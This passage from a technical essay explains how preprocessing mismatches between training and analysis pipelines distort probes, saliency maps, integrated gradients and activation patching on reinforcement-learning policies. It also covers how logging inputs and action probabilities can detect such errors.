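The Stable Baselines3 file also contains statistics for rescaling rewards. These don't affect the policy's input, and the official example turns reward normalization off at test time. But a value network trained on rescaled rewards predicts returns in rescaled units, so an analyst still needs these statistics to compare its predictions with raw returns.

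Current versions of Gymnasium have a setting that freezes the statistics, and the documentation warns that a newly created wrapper won't normalize correctly. An older version had no such setting. Its normalization function updated the statistics on every call, so even normalizing a saved observation by hand changed the result for the next one.

TorchRL, PyTorch's reinforcement learning library, avoids the separate file. According to PyTorch's *RunningMeanStd*, the statistics are buffers, which PyTorch saves along with a module's weights. The checkpoint includes them if the user saves the normalization module. sdpkjc proposed something similar for CleanRL, but the suggested code stored the statistics as ordinary attributes of the agent, which PyTorch leaves out when a script saves only the weights and buffers. The proposal would have worked only if the script saved the whole agent object.

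A downloaded policy can lose its normalization statistics because of a file name. The Hugging Face repository for *ppo-MountainCarContinuous-v0* stores them in `vec_normalize.pkl`, but the training code in RL Baselines3 Zoo looks for `vecnormalize.pkl`, without the underscore. If someone copies the file by hand, keeps its name and resumes training with normalization on, the code doesn't find the file and creates a new normalization wrapper without the saved statistics. It raises no error.

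## What probes report when the inputs are wrong

A simulated robot may fall over within seconds if its policy's normalization statistics are missing. A probe can still predict the robot's speed almost perfectly, because the analyst fits it on activations produced from the same faulty inputs.

Testing the probe on new episodes doesn't reveal the problem. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a study of an agent that plays the box-pushing game Sokoban, trained its probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 more that used a separate set of levels. The separate levels guard against probes that memorize particular levels. But the same pipeline produces the training and test inputs, so any error in it affects both.

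### Why some errors leave accuracy unchanged

Let $z$ be the correct input, written as a list of numbers, and suppose the analysis pipeline produces

$$z' = Az + c,$$

where $A$ is an invertible matrix, meaning that its effect can be undone. Missing normalization has this form if we ignore clipping. So do wrong pixel scaling and a reversed frame stack, which only reorders the numbers.

A linear probe on the correct input predicts $w^\top z + b$. For the faulty input, choose the weights and constant

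$$w' = (A^{-1})^\top w, \qquad b' = b - w'^\top c.$$

The new probe then predicts

$$w'^\top z' + b' = w^\top A^{-1}(Az + c) + b - w^\top A^{-1}c = w^\top z + b.$$

Thus every probe on the correct inputs has a counterpart on the faulty inputs that makes the same prediction in every state. The reverse also holds, because $A$ is invertible. The best probe therefore fits equally well under both pipelines, and if the data determine it uniquely, its test accuracy is also the same. The same holds for logistic regression, because it depends on the input only through $w^\top z + b$.

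The proof assumes that nothing penalizes large weights. In the previous section, feature A had a standard deviation of 0.1, so without normalization its weight must be 10 times as large to give the same prediction. A penalty on the squared weight is then 100 times as large, and a regularized probe may make little use of the feature. *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of robot policies, fits its probes without a penalty. Anand and colleagues stopped training their probes early, which can have a similar effect to a penalty, so their method might be somewhat sensitive to wrong scaling.

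If $A$ isn't invertible, it loses information. A crop removes part of the screen, and copying the newest frame into every slot removes the older frames. No probe can recover what the removed pixels showed unless that can be inferred from the remaining pixels.

### What changes in deeper layers

The proof covers only the input layer. In later layers, missing normalization can leave one unit nearly always on and another nearly always off, as the previous section showed for feature A. The table shows how well a linear probe could recover the feature from each unit alone, again assuming a normal distribution. The score is $R^2$, the share of the variation in the labels that the probe explains. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0.

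| Unit | $R^2$ with correct input | $R^2$ without normalization |
|---|---|---|
| $\max(0,\; z - 0.5)$ | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| $\max(0,\; z - 1.5)$ | 0.20 | 0.01 |

With the correct input, the unit with the lower threshold is off in many states, and the probe can't distinguish between them. Mistakenly skipping normalization makes that unit's activation rise linearly with the feature, which nearly doubles the probe's score. It also removes almost all the information from the unit with the higher threshold.

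A real layer has many units that each combine many features, so the net effect is hard to predict. Higher accuracy is no evidence that an analyst has found the right pipeline.

### Probes on untrained networks

Probes can also be accurate on untrained networks. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) explain in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* that each unit in a random network computes a different function of the input, and with enough units, some weighted sum of them approximates almost any smooth function. In their simulation, a probe for two hidden variables had an $R^2$ close to 1 on an untrained network once the network had about 100 units per layer, the same as on a trained network.

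An untrained network is a useful baseline for a probe. Jenner and colleagues used one when they tested whether Leela represents the move it will make after the opponent's reply. Their probe identified that move's target square with 92% accuracy after layer 12, while the same kind of probe reached 15% on a randomly initialized copy of Leela. Guessing among 64 squares would give less than 2%, so the random activations and the puzzles' regularities account for some of the accuracy, but most of the 92% must come from what Leela learned.

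The comparison came out very differently in Atari. Anand and colleagues scored their probes with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed cases and false alarms. On frames from trained agents' games, probes on an untrained network averaged 0.38 over 22 games. Probes on the features of trained PPO agents averaged 0.27 and scored lower than those on the untrained network in 20 of the games. The Pong agent averaged 21 points, the highest possible score, yet probes on its features scored 0.09. An encoder trained directly on the labels scored 0.87 on Pong, so the images did contain the information.

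Anand and colleagues call the results for trained agents preliminary. Their probes also had to predict the exact value of each variable from 256 options, so a guess one pixel off counted as wrong. A policy can probably win at Pong without that precision. Still, the results give clear reason not to assume that probe scores reflect an agent's skill.

*Improving and Accelerating Offline RL in Large Discrete Action Spaces* (2026) probed a network for actions with 38 parts. An untrained version predicted 76.6% of the individual parts correctly and all 38 parts in 0.10% of cases. After pre-training, these figures rose to 90.0% and 4.52%. The paper takes the 4.52% as a sign that the network learned how the parts fit together, because independent errors would give only 1.83%. But the same calculation for the untrained network gives about 0.004%, and its actual rate was about 25 times higher. This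 could be because some states may be easier than others for every part at once. The improvement over the untrained network is therefore better evidence of learning than the comparison with independent errors.

These baselines show that a probe can decode information that the policy doesn't use. The probe's weights are fitted to decode that information, while the policy's later layers apply fixed weights to the same activations. But a policy may have learned to use what random layers preserve. *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder* (2026) describes Atari agents whose convolutional layers keep their random starting weights, so the trained layers receive only the random layers' output.

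Probe accuracy carries some information about learning. In *Sliding Puzzles Gym* (2024), a benchmark of picture puzzles, agents with more accurate probes needed fewer steps to reach 80% success (a correlation of −0.81). Part of this correlation may be due to puzzle difficulty, because training on a larger pool of pictures lowered both probe accuracy and performance. The correlation is also across different agents, so it doesn't help an analyst check the inputs of a single agent.

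### Finding a variable the policy never received

Suppose a Pong policy was trained on images with the score cropped off. The analyst instead resizes the whole screen to 84 by 84 pixels, fits a probe for the score and gets high accuracy. The analyst then reports that the policy keeps track of the score, perhaps to play more cautiously when it is ahead. This is a false positive, because the policy never received the score in training and can't use it in normal play.

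Such a probe has a good chance of working whatever the network learned. On frames from random play, probes on Anand and colleagues' untrained network averaged 0.58 for variables such as scores, clocks and lives, and 0.19 for small objects such as balls. Running the probe on an untrained network would help, because a similar score would show that training isn't needed to explain the result, though it wouldn't show that the crop was missing.

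### Missing a variable the policy uses

Wrong inputs can cause a false negative. Suppose the analyst copies one saved frame into all four slots and fits a probe for the ball's velocity. If the ball is equally likely to be moving left or right at each position, and nothing else on the screen indicates its direction, the probe can do no better than chance on direction. The analyst concludes that the policy doesn't represent velocity, although the network might represent it well when given four different frames.

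The result may be less clear-cut in practice. With max-pooling, a moving ball leaves a smear whose length shows the ball's speed but not its direction. The opponent's paddle also tends to follow the ball, so it provides some information about the ball's motion. An analyst could then find moderate accuracy and describe the network as representing velocity weakly, when the probe has only used features that correlate with velocity.

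### Labels from a different moment

Probes need labels as well as inputs. According to ALE's FAQ, the emulator doesn't provide object positions. Anand and colleagues read annotated code for 22 games and worked out where each game stores these positions in memory. OCAtari, a newer tool that extracts objects from memory or the image, lists more than 50 games.

The memory doesn't always match the picture on the screen. *Entombed* (2018), a study of an Atari 2600 game, explains that the console had no memory for a complete image, so the game's code had to supply each line just before the television drew it. The game updates the object positions in memory at another point in its cycle, so after a frame they may already describe the next picture. In *Timing of input/frame advance*, a forum thread, a user of two other emulators reports that position values had already changed at some frame boundaries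 but not at others.

Max-pooling can also hide which way an object is moving. Suppose the labels come from the last frame of the agent step. A ball moving right from position 60 to 62 across the two pooled frames produces the same image as one moving left from 62 to 60, but the first is labeled 62 and the second 60. Anand and colleagues pooled two frames and didn't stack them, so their networks would have had to infer the direction from something else. This may be one reason why even their encoder trained on the labels scored only 0.66 on small objects, against 0.81 for the position of the player's character, though small objects are also harder to detect.

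A larger error can come from the analyst's own loop. In the example that Mila, the institute behind Anand and colleagues' labels, gives for its software, each step returns an observation with its labels, but the initial reset returns only an observation. An analyst who saves everything in two lists ends up with one more observation than labels. Deleting the last observation makes the lengths match, but pairs each observation with the labels of the next one:

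| Position in the list | Ball in the newest frame | Correct label | Label in the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 | 48 |
| 2 | 48 | 48 | 56 |
| 3 | 56 | 56 | 64 |

How much this matters depends on the network and the metric. For a network that receives single frames and can't tell which way the ball is moving, the label is equally likely to be 8 pixels to the left or right of the ball. A probe that must predict the exact position is right at most half the time. But if the ball's positions are spread evenly over 160 pixels, a regression probe still reaches an $R^2$ of about 0.97, so the analyst is unlikely to notice the problem.

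A network with a frame stack can fit the wrong labels perfectly between bounces, because the next position follows from the last two:

$$x_{t+1} = 2x_t - x_{t-1}.$$

If the activations represent both positions linearly, they also represent any linear combination of the two, and the probe recovers it. Someone who thinks the labels are correct will conclude that the network represents the ball's current position. An analyst who shifts the labels by another step to test for planning will think the probe predicts one step ahead when it predicts two.

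Drawing the labelled position on the saved frame can reveal a timing error, which puts the label ahead of the ball or behind it, so the gap switches sides when the ball reverses direction. The numbers in memory may also differ from screen coordinates by a constant, but that gap stays the same whichever way the ball moves.

Velocity labels also depend on the step length. In OCAtari's RAM extraction mode, each object stores its position at the previous time step. If one step covers four emulator frames, a ball moving 2 pixels per frame has a position difference of 8 pixels. If OCAtari runs inside the frame-skipping wrapper and reads the memory after every frame, the difference is 2 pixels. Rescaling all the labels by the same factor doesn't affect $R^2$, but mixing recordings made in both ways does.

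OCAtari can also produce stacks of four 84-by-84 grey images, but unlike Stable Baselines3, it uses only the last screen of each step, without pooling, and fills the stack with copies at a reset. An analyst can therefore use OCAtari's labels but has to take the images from the policy's own pipeline.

### Testing a probe across pipelines

A probe can detect a mismatch if the analyst doesn't refit it. The test is to fit the probe on activations from logged training inputs, then apply it unchanged to activations from the analysis pipeline. For probes on the input layer that recover the raw values of features A and B, missing normalization gives these results:

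| Probe fitted on | Probe tested on | $R^2$ for feature A | $R^2$ for feature B |
|---|---|---|---|
| correct inputs | correct inputs | 1 | 1 |
| faulty inputs | faulty inputs | 1 | 1 |
| correct inputs | faulty inputs | −1.25 | −80 |

A negative $R^2$ means the probe does worse than always predicting the average. *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough* reports large negative values as −1, which shows that a probe has failed but would make features A and B look equally bad.

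Logged training inputs are hard to find. *An Atari Model Zoo* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2018) provides a close substitute for seven algorithms and 55 games. Each saved model was run for 2,500 timesteps in its training environment, and the raw frames, processed four-frame observations, game memory and hidden-layer activations were stored. An analyst can turn the memory into labels, fit a probe on the stored activations, and test it on activations from a rebuilt pipeline. The collection also includes models saved before any training, which can serve as the random baseline. But 2,500 timesteps is far less than the 35,000 frames that Anand and colleagues used, so regression probes for a few variables are more realistic than 256-way classifiers.

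A sharp fall indicates a mismatch only if the two sets of inputs come from similar states. Kutluozen and colleagues use much the same test for another purpose, fitting a probe on images in one visual style and testing it on another. They treat poor transfer as a sign that the network hasn't learned the variable in a general way. To rule out this explanation, the analyst should process the same recorded states with both pipelines where possible. Testing the probe on logged episodes that weren't used to fit it also helps, since a probe that already fails there has overfitted.

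A steady probe score is weaker evidence about the inputs than a fall, because each probe is sensitive to only some errors. A probe for the position of a stationary paddle has the same output when the frame stack is reversed. A velocity probe is much better at detecting mistakes in skipping and stacking. If its output is four times the true velocity after a double frame skip, and the ball moves left as often as right, its $R^2$ falls from 1 to −8. A probe for vertical position is good at detecting a crop.

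A scaling error can leave a probe's classification accuracy unchanged, just as it can leave a policy's top action unchanged. If a probe decides between left and right by the sign of a weighted sum with no constant term, multiplying every activation by 255 changes its predicted probabilities but not its decisions. The analyst should therefore compare the probe's loss as well as its accuracy, because the loss penalizes confident mistakes.

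## What attributions and interventions report when the inputs are wrong

A probe can adapt to wrong inputs because the analyst fits its weights after the network is trained. Attributions and activation patching measure the trained network's response without fitting any weights, so a pipeline error directly affects the result. That result may still look convincing and pass the usual checks.

### Gradients and their units

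A gradient map shows how fast a chosen output, usually one action's score, changes when each input number changes slightly. The pipeline determines both the input at which the analyst computes the gradient and the input's units.

The units matter even when nothing is wrong. If $z = (x-m)/s$ is the normalized value of a raw feature $x$, then

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x} = \frac{1}{s}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial z}.$$

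Features A and B from the section on normalization have standard deviations of 0.1 and 10. If both have a gradient of 1 in normalized units, their raw gradients are 10 and 0.1. Both pairs of numbers are correct. The normalized gradients compare the effects of a typical-sized change in each feature, while the raw gradients compare the effects of a one-unit change, which could be a metre for one feature and a radian per second for the other.

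Suppose the analyst forgets the normalization, and the network computes $f = z_A + z_B$. The software differentiates with respect to whatever enters the first layer, so it returns a gradient of 1 for each input, but the analyst believes these are gradients per raw unit.

| Gradient | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, per standard deviation | 1 | 1 |
| Correct, per raw unit | 10 | 0.1 |
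| No normalization, mistaken for "per raw unit" | 1 | 1 |
| The same, converted to "per standard deviation" | 0.1 | 10 |

A careful analyst who makes the conversion in the last row will report that B matters 100 times as much as A, even though the policy is equally sensitive to both.

In a real network, the gradient also depends on which units are active. A unit that computes $\max(0, z-\theta)$ has a gradient of 1 when it is active and 0 when it isn't, so its average gradient is the share of states in which it is active. Missing normalization can raise that share to almost 1 for one unit and lower it to almost 0 for another (see the section on normalization).

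Wrong pixel scaling can leave a gradient map unchanged. In a network without biases, multiplying the image by 255 keeps the same units active, so the gradients of the action scores stay the same, although the gradients of the action probabilities change. For two actions whose scores should differ by 0.1, the missing scaling makes the probability gradients about 30 billion times smaller. Trained networks have biases, so the score gradients will change somewhat, but a map that looks normal is still poor evidence that the scaling is right.

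### Integrated gradients and the baseline

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, distinguish local attributions, which describe tiny changes around the input, from global ones, which describe a feature's effect relative to a baseline. Integrated gradients is a global method. It moves the input in a straight line from a baseline $z'$ to its actual value $z$, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies by the distance:

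$$R_i = (z_i - z'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(z' + \alpha(z-z')\big)}{\partial z_i}\,d\alpha.$$

The attributions add up to $f(z) - f(z')$, a property called completeness, which gives the analyst a simple check on the calculation. Here are the results for the same two-feature network in a state where both features are one standard deviation above their means (raw values of 1.3 and 10):

| Pipeline | Baseline | Feature A | Feature B | Sum |
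|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | the average state | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Correct | every raw value zero | 13 | 1 | 14 |
| No normalization | zeros | 1.3 | 10 | 11.3 |

The first two rows are both correct, but one compares the state with the average state and the other compares it with a state in which feature A is 12 standard deviations below its mean. The last row also passes the completeness check, but its attributions are for an output that the policy never produces in this state.

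An input's attribution should not depend on its units, a requirement that *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) calls affine scale invariance. For example, a temperature should receive the same attribution in Celsius as in Fahrenheit. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) explains that this assumes the model is adjusted along with the input and the baseline. A pipeline mismatch changes the input but not the model, so the invariance does not apply.

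Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, showed what happens when only the baseline stays behind. They trained a network on handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, then built a twin for values from −1 to 0. To cancel the shift $m$, they changed only the first layer's biases:

$$b_2 = b_1 - w^\top m.$$

The twin networks gave identical outputs and identical gradient maps. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gave different maps, because zero is black in the first encoding and white in the second. Using the darkest pixel value as the baseline made the maps agree again. But when Kindermans and colleagues shifted the pixels by a checkerboard pattern instead of a constant, the checkerboard appeared in the map with either baseline. In these experiments, each network's input encoding matched its weights. In a mismatched pipeline, the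 input shifts without a correction to the biases, so the outputs change too.

Pong never shows an all-black screen like the one used as a black baseline. Its background has a brightness of 87, or 0.34 after scaling, so every background pixel differs from the baseline and can receive credit. Using an image of the empty court as the baseline avoids this if it goes through the same pipeline as the other images. If the analyst saves it as 8-bit values and subtracts it from a scaled image, the difference at each background pixel is −86.7 instead of 0.

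In *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, Koenen and Wright (2024) measured how much input scaling affects attributions when it is the same in training and analysis. They trained networks on simulated data with 12 features whose true effects they knew. Some networks received raw values, some standardized values, and others values divided by each feature's largest absolute value. The networks predicted about equally well. But attribution methods with a baseline of zero recovered nonlinear effects less accurately from data that were not centred on zero, and using each feature's mean as the baseline largely fixed this. A good baseline can therefore compensate for awkward scaling in training, but it can't correct for inputs scaled differently from the training data.

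### Perturbation maps and the meaning of "removed"

Perturbation methods alter part of the input and measure the change in the output. The simplest, occlusion, replaces a patch with a fixed value, often zero. Zero is black in a scaled image, the average value in normalized robot data, and possibly a value the robot never reaches in raw robot data. The same occlusion code therefore changes the input in different ways under different pipelines.

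The size of the patch on the raw screen depends on the pipeline too. Greydanus and colleagues blurred the image through a soft circular mask with a standard deviation of 5 pixels. They had halved the resolution, so this is 10 raw pixels in each direction. In an 84-by-84 image of the whole screen, the same mask has a standard deviation of 9.5 raw pixels horizontally and 12.5 vertically. The difference is small, but patch size can matter a lot. In an example from Ancona and colleagues, only larger patches produce a map focused on the main subject of the picture.

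A reversed frame stack can make an attribution map highlight the wrong place. In the earlier example, the ball was at position 64 in the newest frame and at 40 in the oldest. The network learned to treat the last slot as the newest frame, but the reversed stack puts the oldest frame there. If the network relies mostly on the last slot, and the analyst sums the attribution scores from all four slots and draws them over the newest frame, the bright spot will be 24 pixels behind the ball. The analyst could easily conclude, mistakenly, that the policy tracks where the ball has been.

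Missing pixel scaling may again go unnoticed in the saliency map. Greydanus and colleagues' score is a squared difference, so in a network without biases, inputs that are 255 times too large make the score 65,025 (255²) times as large at every pixel. The picture doesn't change if the plotting code adjusts the colours to the largest value.

Even with correct inputs, saliency maps are sensitive to the analyst's choices. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) tested five methods on agents for four games. Each test started with a fully obscured image, uncovered a map's highest-ranked pixels, and measured how quickly the network's output recovered. For Pac-Man's value estimates, maps made with black patches scored 3.08 when the test also obscured the image with black, but 0.54 when it used random noise, below the 0.85 for randomly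 generated maps. Maps made with grey patches scored well with noise (2.98) and poorly with black.

A test that compares an attribution map with the network's response to the same input can't reveal a pipeline mismatch, because a map of a wrong input can score just as well as a map of the right one.

Greydanus and colleagues provided the best evidence that perturbation maps can find real features by testing them on a feature they had planted. They trained agents to copy an expert and put "hint pixels" showing the expert's most likely move at the top of each frame. Control agents received random hints. The two groups played alike, but the maps clearly showed that only the first group relied on the hints. If the analysis pipeline had left out the hint pixels, the maps could not have shown this, just as a map of CoinRun without the painted velocity can't show that the policy uses it.

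### Activation patching

Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the network (the source run) into another (the target run). Suppose the activation comes from a unit that computes $\max(0, z-0.5)$ for feature A, whose raw value is 1.3 in the source run and 1.2 in the target run.

| Source run | Target run | Activation in the target run | Inserted activation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
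| Correct | Correct | 0 | 0.5 | +0.5 |
| No normalization | No normalization | 0.7 | 0.8 | +0.1 |
| Correct | No normalization | 0.7 | 0.5 | −0.2 |

When both runs have the same error, the effect shrinks to a fifth of its proper size. Researchers often report the effect as a share of the total difference in output between the two runs, which can hide the shrinkage. For example, if the output depended only on this unit, patching would restore 100% of the difference in both of the first two rows.

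Without normalization, a unit with a threshold of 1.5 is almost never active, so patching it does nothing. The analyst would conclude that the unit plays no causal role. This would be a false negative, because the unit responds to high values of the feature in normal play.

In the last row of the table, the effect has the wrong sign. This can happen when the source activations come from a training log or a published archive and the target run uses a rebuilt environment. Patching then has an effect even between two runs of the same state. If the raw value is 1.2 in both, the patch changes the activation from 0.7 to 0. The analyst would attribute a difference between the two pipelines to the game. Jenner and colleagues avoided a related problem by finetuning Leela's network before patching, so that blank history planes were normal inputs in both runs.

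Other interventions on activations have similar weaknesses. Greydanus and colleagues reduced the values in their agents' memory by 1% and found that the Pong and Breakout agents were most sensitive to this just before the ball met the paddle. They call the result preliminary. If an analyst repeated the experiment but mistakenly cleared the memory before every frame, there would be nothing to reduce, and memory would appear irrelevant.

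### Maps from the wrong model

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, investigated whether attributions help people find bugs. They grouped bugs by whether they came from the training data, the model, or the input at test time, and gave a "pre-processing mismatch" as one example of the last group.

For their experiment on test-time bugs, they used Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothes. They computed attributions for each picture with a model trained on such pictures, then with three models trained on other data, and compared the maps for 190 pictures. Structural similarity measures how alike two images look, with 1 meaning identical. Rank correlation compares the order of the pixels from most to least important, with 0 meaning no relationship. The results for gradient maps were:

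| Training data of the other model | Structural similarity | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.70 | 0.001 |
| Birds and dogs | 0.70 | 0.001 |
| ImageNet photographs | 0.57 | −0.002 |

A model that had never seen clothes produced maps that looked much like the right ones but ranked the pixels in an unrelated order. The rankings agreed more closely for a few methods. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient map, had a rank correlation of 0.51 between the clothes model and the digits model. This doesn't necessarily make it a better method, because Adebayo and colleagues also found that its maps barely changed when they randomized the network's higher layers.

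In one study, 54 people acted as quality testers for a company selling an animal-recognition model. They saw pictures of dogs with the model's predictions and attribution maps, then rated how likely they were to recommend the model. They rejected a model tested on breeds it had not been trained on, but mainly because its predictions were wrong, not because of the maps. Errors are harder to spot in a game-playing policy, because few single moves in Pong are as obviously wrong as a misidentified breed is to someone who knows dogs.

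Adebayo and colleagues named preprocessing errors as a bug but did not test one. They swapped the model and kept the images fixed, which is the reverse of a pipeline mismatch. A policy given mismatched inputs has still learned the right task, so its attribution maps might be closer to the truth than those of a model trained on birds. Their result is good evidence that people can't validate a map by looking at it, but it doesn't show how much a given pipeline error changes the map.

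Huber and colleagues found a related weakness in the method that Greydanus and colleagues introduced for Atari. Its maps stayed fairly similar when Huber and colleagues randomized the output layer's weights, although these weights directly determine the action. Measuring only the score of the chosen action, instead of all the scores, made the maps much more sensitive to the weights.

### Later tests with altered inputs

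*ML-EXray* (2021) tested real preprocessing bugs in image models on mobile devices. A different resizing method changed classification accuracy by 1% to 3%. In object detection, swapped colour channels or wrong normalization lowered the standard accuracy measure by up to 4%, while the resizing method made a difference of only 0.1%. These bugs are relevant here, but the paper measured their effect on accuracy, and a classifier can keep its accuracy while relying on different pixels.

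*Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Korkmaz, 2024) comes closer to testing attributions. Korkmaz altered the images given to trained Atari policies in ways meant to be imperceptible to people. For each alteration, Korkmaz collected states from play and computed, for each state, the gradient that most quickly pushes the policy away from its preferred action. Korkmaz then found the single pattern of pixels that best summarizes these gradients. The scores below show how well the pattern from each run accounts for the gradients in an unaltered run, where 1 is the best possible score.

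| Change to the images | Freeway | BankHeist | RoadRunner | Pong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (a second run) | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.49 |
| Brightness and contrast | 0.87 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Compression artifacts | 0.91 | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.49 |
| Blur | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.08 |

The change in brightness and contrast is a linear transformation of the pixel values, like a scaling error, and blur resembles the effect of a poorly chosen resizing method. Both substantially changed the pattern of pixel sensitivity in most games. Slight changes in an image can therefore alter which pixels a policy is most sensitive to, and the effect depends heavily on the game.

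The effect could be much larger or smaller in an interpretability run. The policies acted on the altered images and so reached different states, which means the scores reflect both the altered images and the change in states. Even two unaltered runs of Pong agreed only about halfway. The method also summarizes a whole set of states in one pattern, while analysts usually draw a map for each frame.

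### Plausible stories about wrong maps

Analysts rarely test their interpretations of saliency maps. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) searched 90 papers and found that 11 of them used these maps as evidence for a total of 46 claims about game-playing agents. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, and only three came with further experimental evidence.

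Atrey and colleagues then tested three explanations of their own by changing the state of the game. In Breakout, the map highlighted the area around a gap in the bricks, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels. When they moved the bricks sideways or mirrored the scene, the highlighting didn't reliably follow the gap. In Amidar, a maze game, the map highlighted the displayed score. Changing the score lowered the agent's rewards by differing amounts, but the highlighting barely changed. The map also seemed to highlight enemies more strongly when they were near the player, but measurements showed no substantial relationship with distance.

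These maps misled people without any known pipeline error, and a map computed from the wrong inputs is at least as easy to explain. In one Pong map, the ball was hardly highlighted, which Greydanus and colleagues explained by overfitting. An analyst could get a similar map by copying one frame into all four slots of a policy's frame stack, because the ball would no longer move and the policy might respond to it less. The analyst could then blame overfitting even if the policy follows the ball well when it receives the correct frames.

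Greydanus and colleagues probably didn't make this kind of error. Their network received one frame at a time, and after the agent played a winning shot, the map centred on the ball, so the ball was in the input and could affect the output.

Comparing several attribution methods doesn't show whether the input is wrong. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Disagreement between methods is therefore normal and doesn't indicate a wrong input. The methods can also agree when the input is wrong, because they all receive the same array.

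The experiments that Atrey and colleagues recommend can also miss a pipeline mismatch. If an analyst moves the bricks in the game and then processes the new screen with the wrong pipeline, the maps from before and after the move both contain the error. An analyst who also measures rewards, as they did in Amidar, may notice that the agent plays badly.

### Deliberate and accidental changes

Perturbation methods already show the network images that the game never produces. Atrey and colleagues write that such changes are not "naturalistic" and that the network's output may not be well defined for them. It may therefore seem inconsistent to accept a blurred image but worry about a slightly different resizing method.

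The two differ in what the analyst compares. Let $d$ be the deliberate change, and let $p$ and $q$ be the training and analysis pipelines, as before. With the correct pipeline, the analyst measures

$$f(p(s)+d) - f(p(s)).$$

The second term is the policy's real output in state $s$, and $d$ is the only difference between the two inputs. With the wrong pipeline, the analyst measures

$$f(q(s)+d) - f(q(s)).$$

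Now neither term is the policy's real output. The comparison starts from the wrong place, and the analyst doesn't know it.

If $f$ were linear, the error would cancel and the two expressions would be equal. Many networks are linear over small regions of their input, within which no unit switches on or off. An error of one grey level in a few pixels will usually switch few units, so most of the error should cancel. Missing normalization can switch a large share of the first layer's units, in which case the two results need not be similar.

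Huber and colleagues found that black patches, grey patches and blur can produce conflicting explanations of the same decision, so a perturbation map is modest evidence even when the pipeline has no errors. An analyst can reduce this problem by repeating the analysis with each type of perturbation and keeping only the findings that appear with all of them. But this may not remove findings caused by a pipeline error, because every repetition uses the same pipeline.

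## Detecting and preventing a mismatch

To detect a mismatch, the analyst needs data from the training run to compare with the analysis, because repeating the analysis with the same pipeline can't show that the pipeline is wrong. A log of the arrays the policy received allows the strongest test. Action probabilities, summary statistics and average scores allow progressively weaker tests.

### Comparing arrays element by element

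The best time to make the log is at the end of training, while the original environment still exists. The policy plays a few episodes, and the researcher stores every raw emulator frame and each array the policy receives. For 200 agent steps of an Atari game with a frame skip of 4, the raw colour screens take up about 81 MB before compression and the stacked arrays take up less than 6 MB.

The analyst later passes the raw frames through the rebuilt pipeline. Wrappers read frames from an environment, so the analyst needs a small stand-in environment that returns the logged frames in order. It must also return the logged rewards, lives and end-of-episode signals, which determine when the wrappers stop skipping frames and clear the frame stack.

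For 8-bit images, the two sets of arrays should be identical. For normalized values, a tolerance of about 0.00001 allows for rounding differences between processors. If the test fails, the pattern of differences often points to the cause:

| Where the arrays differ | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Only in the first three observations of each episode | padding rule |
| In most slots, but they match in reverse order | stack order |
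| Only in the older slots | missing or copied history, or an uncleared stack |
| By the same factor at every pixel | pixel scaling |
| By a different scale and shift for each feature | normalization statistics |
| By an amount that changes during the replay | statistics that are still updating |
| Only at the edges of objects | resizing method, or the order of pooling and grey conversion |

The log has to include resets. A wrong padding rule affects only 3 observations in an episode of 1,000 agent steps, so a random sample of 100 observations has a 74% chance of missing it.

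The main errors the replay misses are in the environment itself, because the stand-in replaces it. If `ALE/Pong-v5` skips four frames internally and the wrapper skips four more, the replay still passes, since the stand-in returns one frame per call. The replay also can't detect a missing rendering option, such as the one that paints velocity into CoinRun's observations.

To cover these settings, the researcher can also log the random seed and the actions. The analyst then repeats the actions in the rebuilt environment, which should reproduce the logged observations exactly if the game is deterministic. With sticky actions, both runs also need the same random draws. A quicker way to check frame skip alone is to read the running frame number that the Atari environments return with each step. It should rise by 4 per agent step, but rises by 16 under a double skip.

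### Comparing action probabilities

A much smaller log is enough to compare the policy's outputs. It contains the seed, the actions and the probability of every available action, which take about 5 KB for 200 agent steps of Pong. The analyst replays the actions in the rebuilt environment and recomputes the probabilities.

Training keeps changing the weights, so the researcher should save a checkpoint and then log the probabilities that the saved weights produce. The recomputed probabilities should match the logged ones to about four decimal places.

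This test also covers processing inside the policy, such as Stable Baselines3's division by 255, which a comparison of the environment's output would miss. But the probabilities and the activations under study must come from the same forward pass. If the analyst tests the usual prediction function but records activations by calling an inner module, the test does not check the recordings.

Action probabilities can also be nearly identical when the network's scores differ widely. With two actions, a score difference of 10 gives the better action a probability of 0.99995, and a difference of 20 gives 0.999999998. Comparing the raw scores avoids this problem. If the network also produces value estimates, comparing them checks a second output that an input error might change.

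An agent can perform as well in analysis as it did in training even if its inputs differ. Suppose the training images had no score display and the analysis images do. If the extra pixels barely affect the policy's choices, comparing performance won't reveal the mismatch, but a probe may still find the displayed score in the activations.

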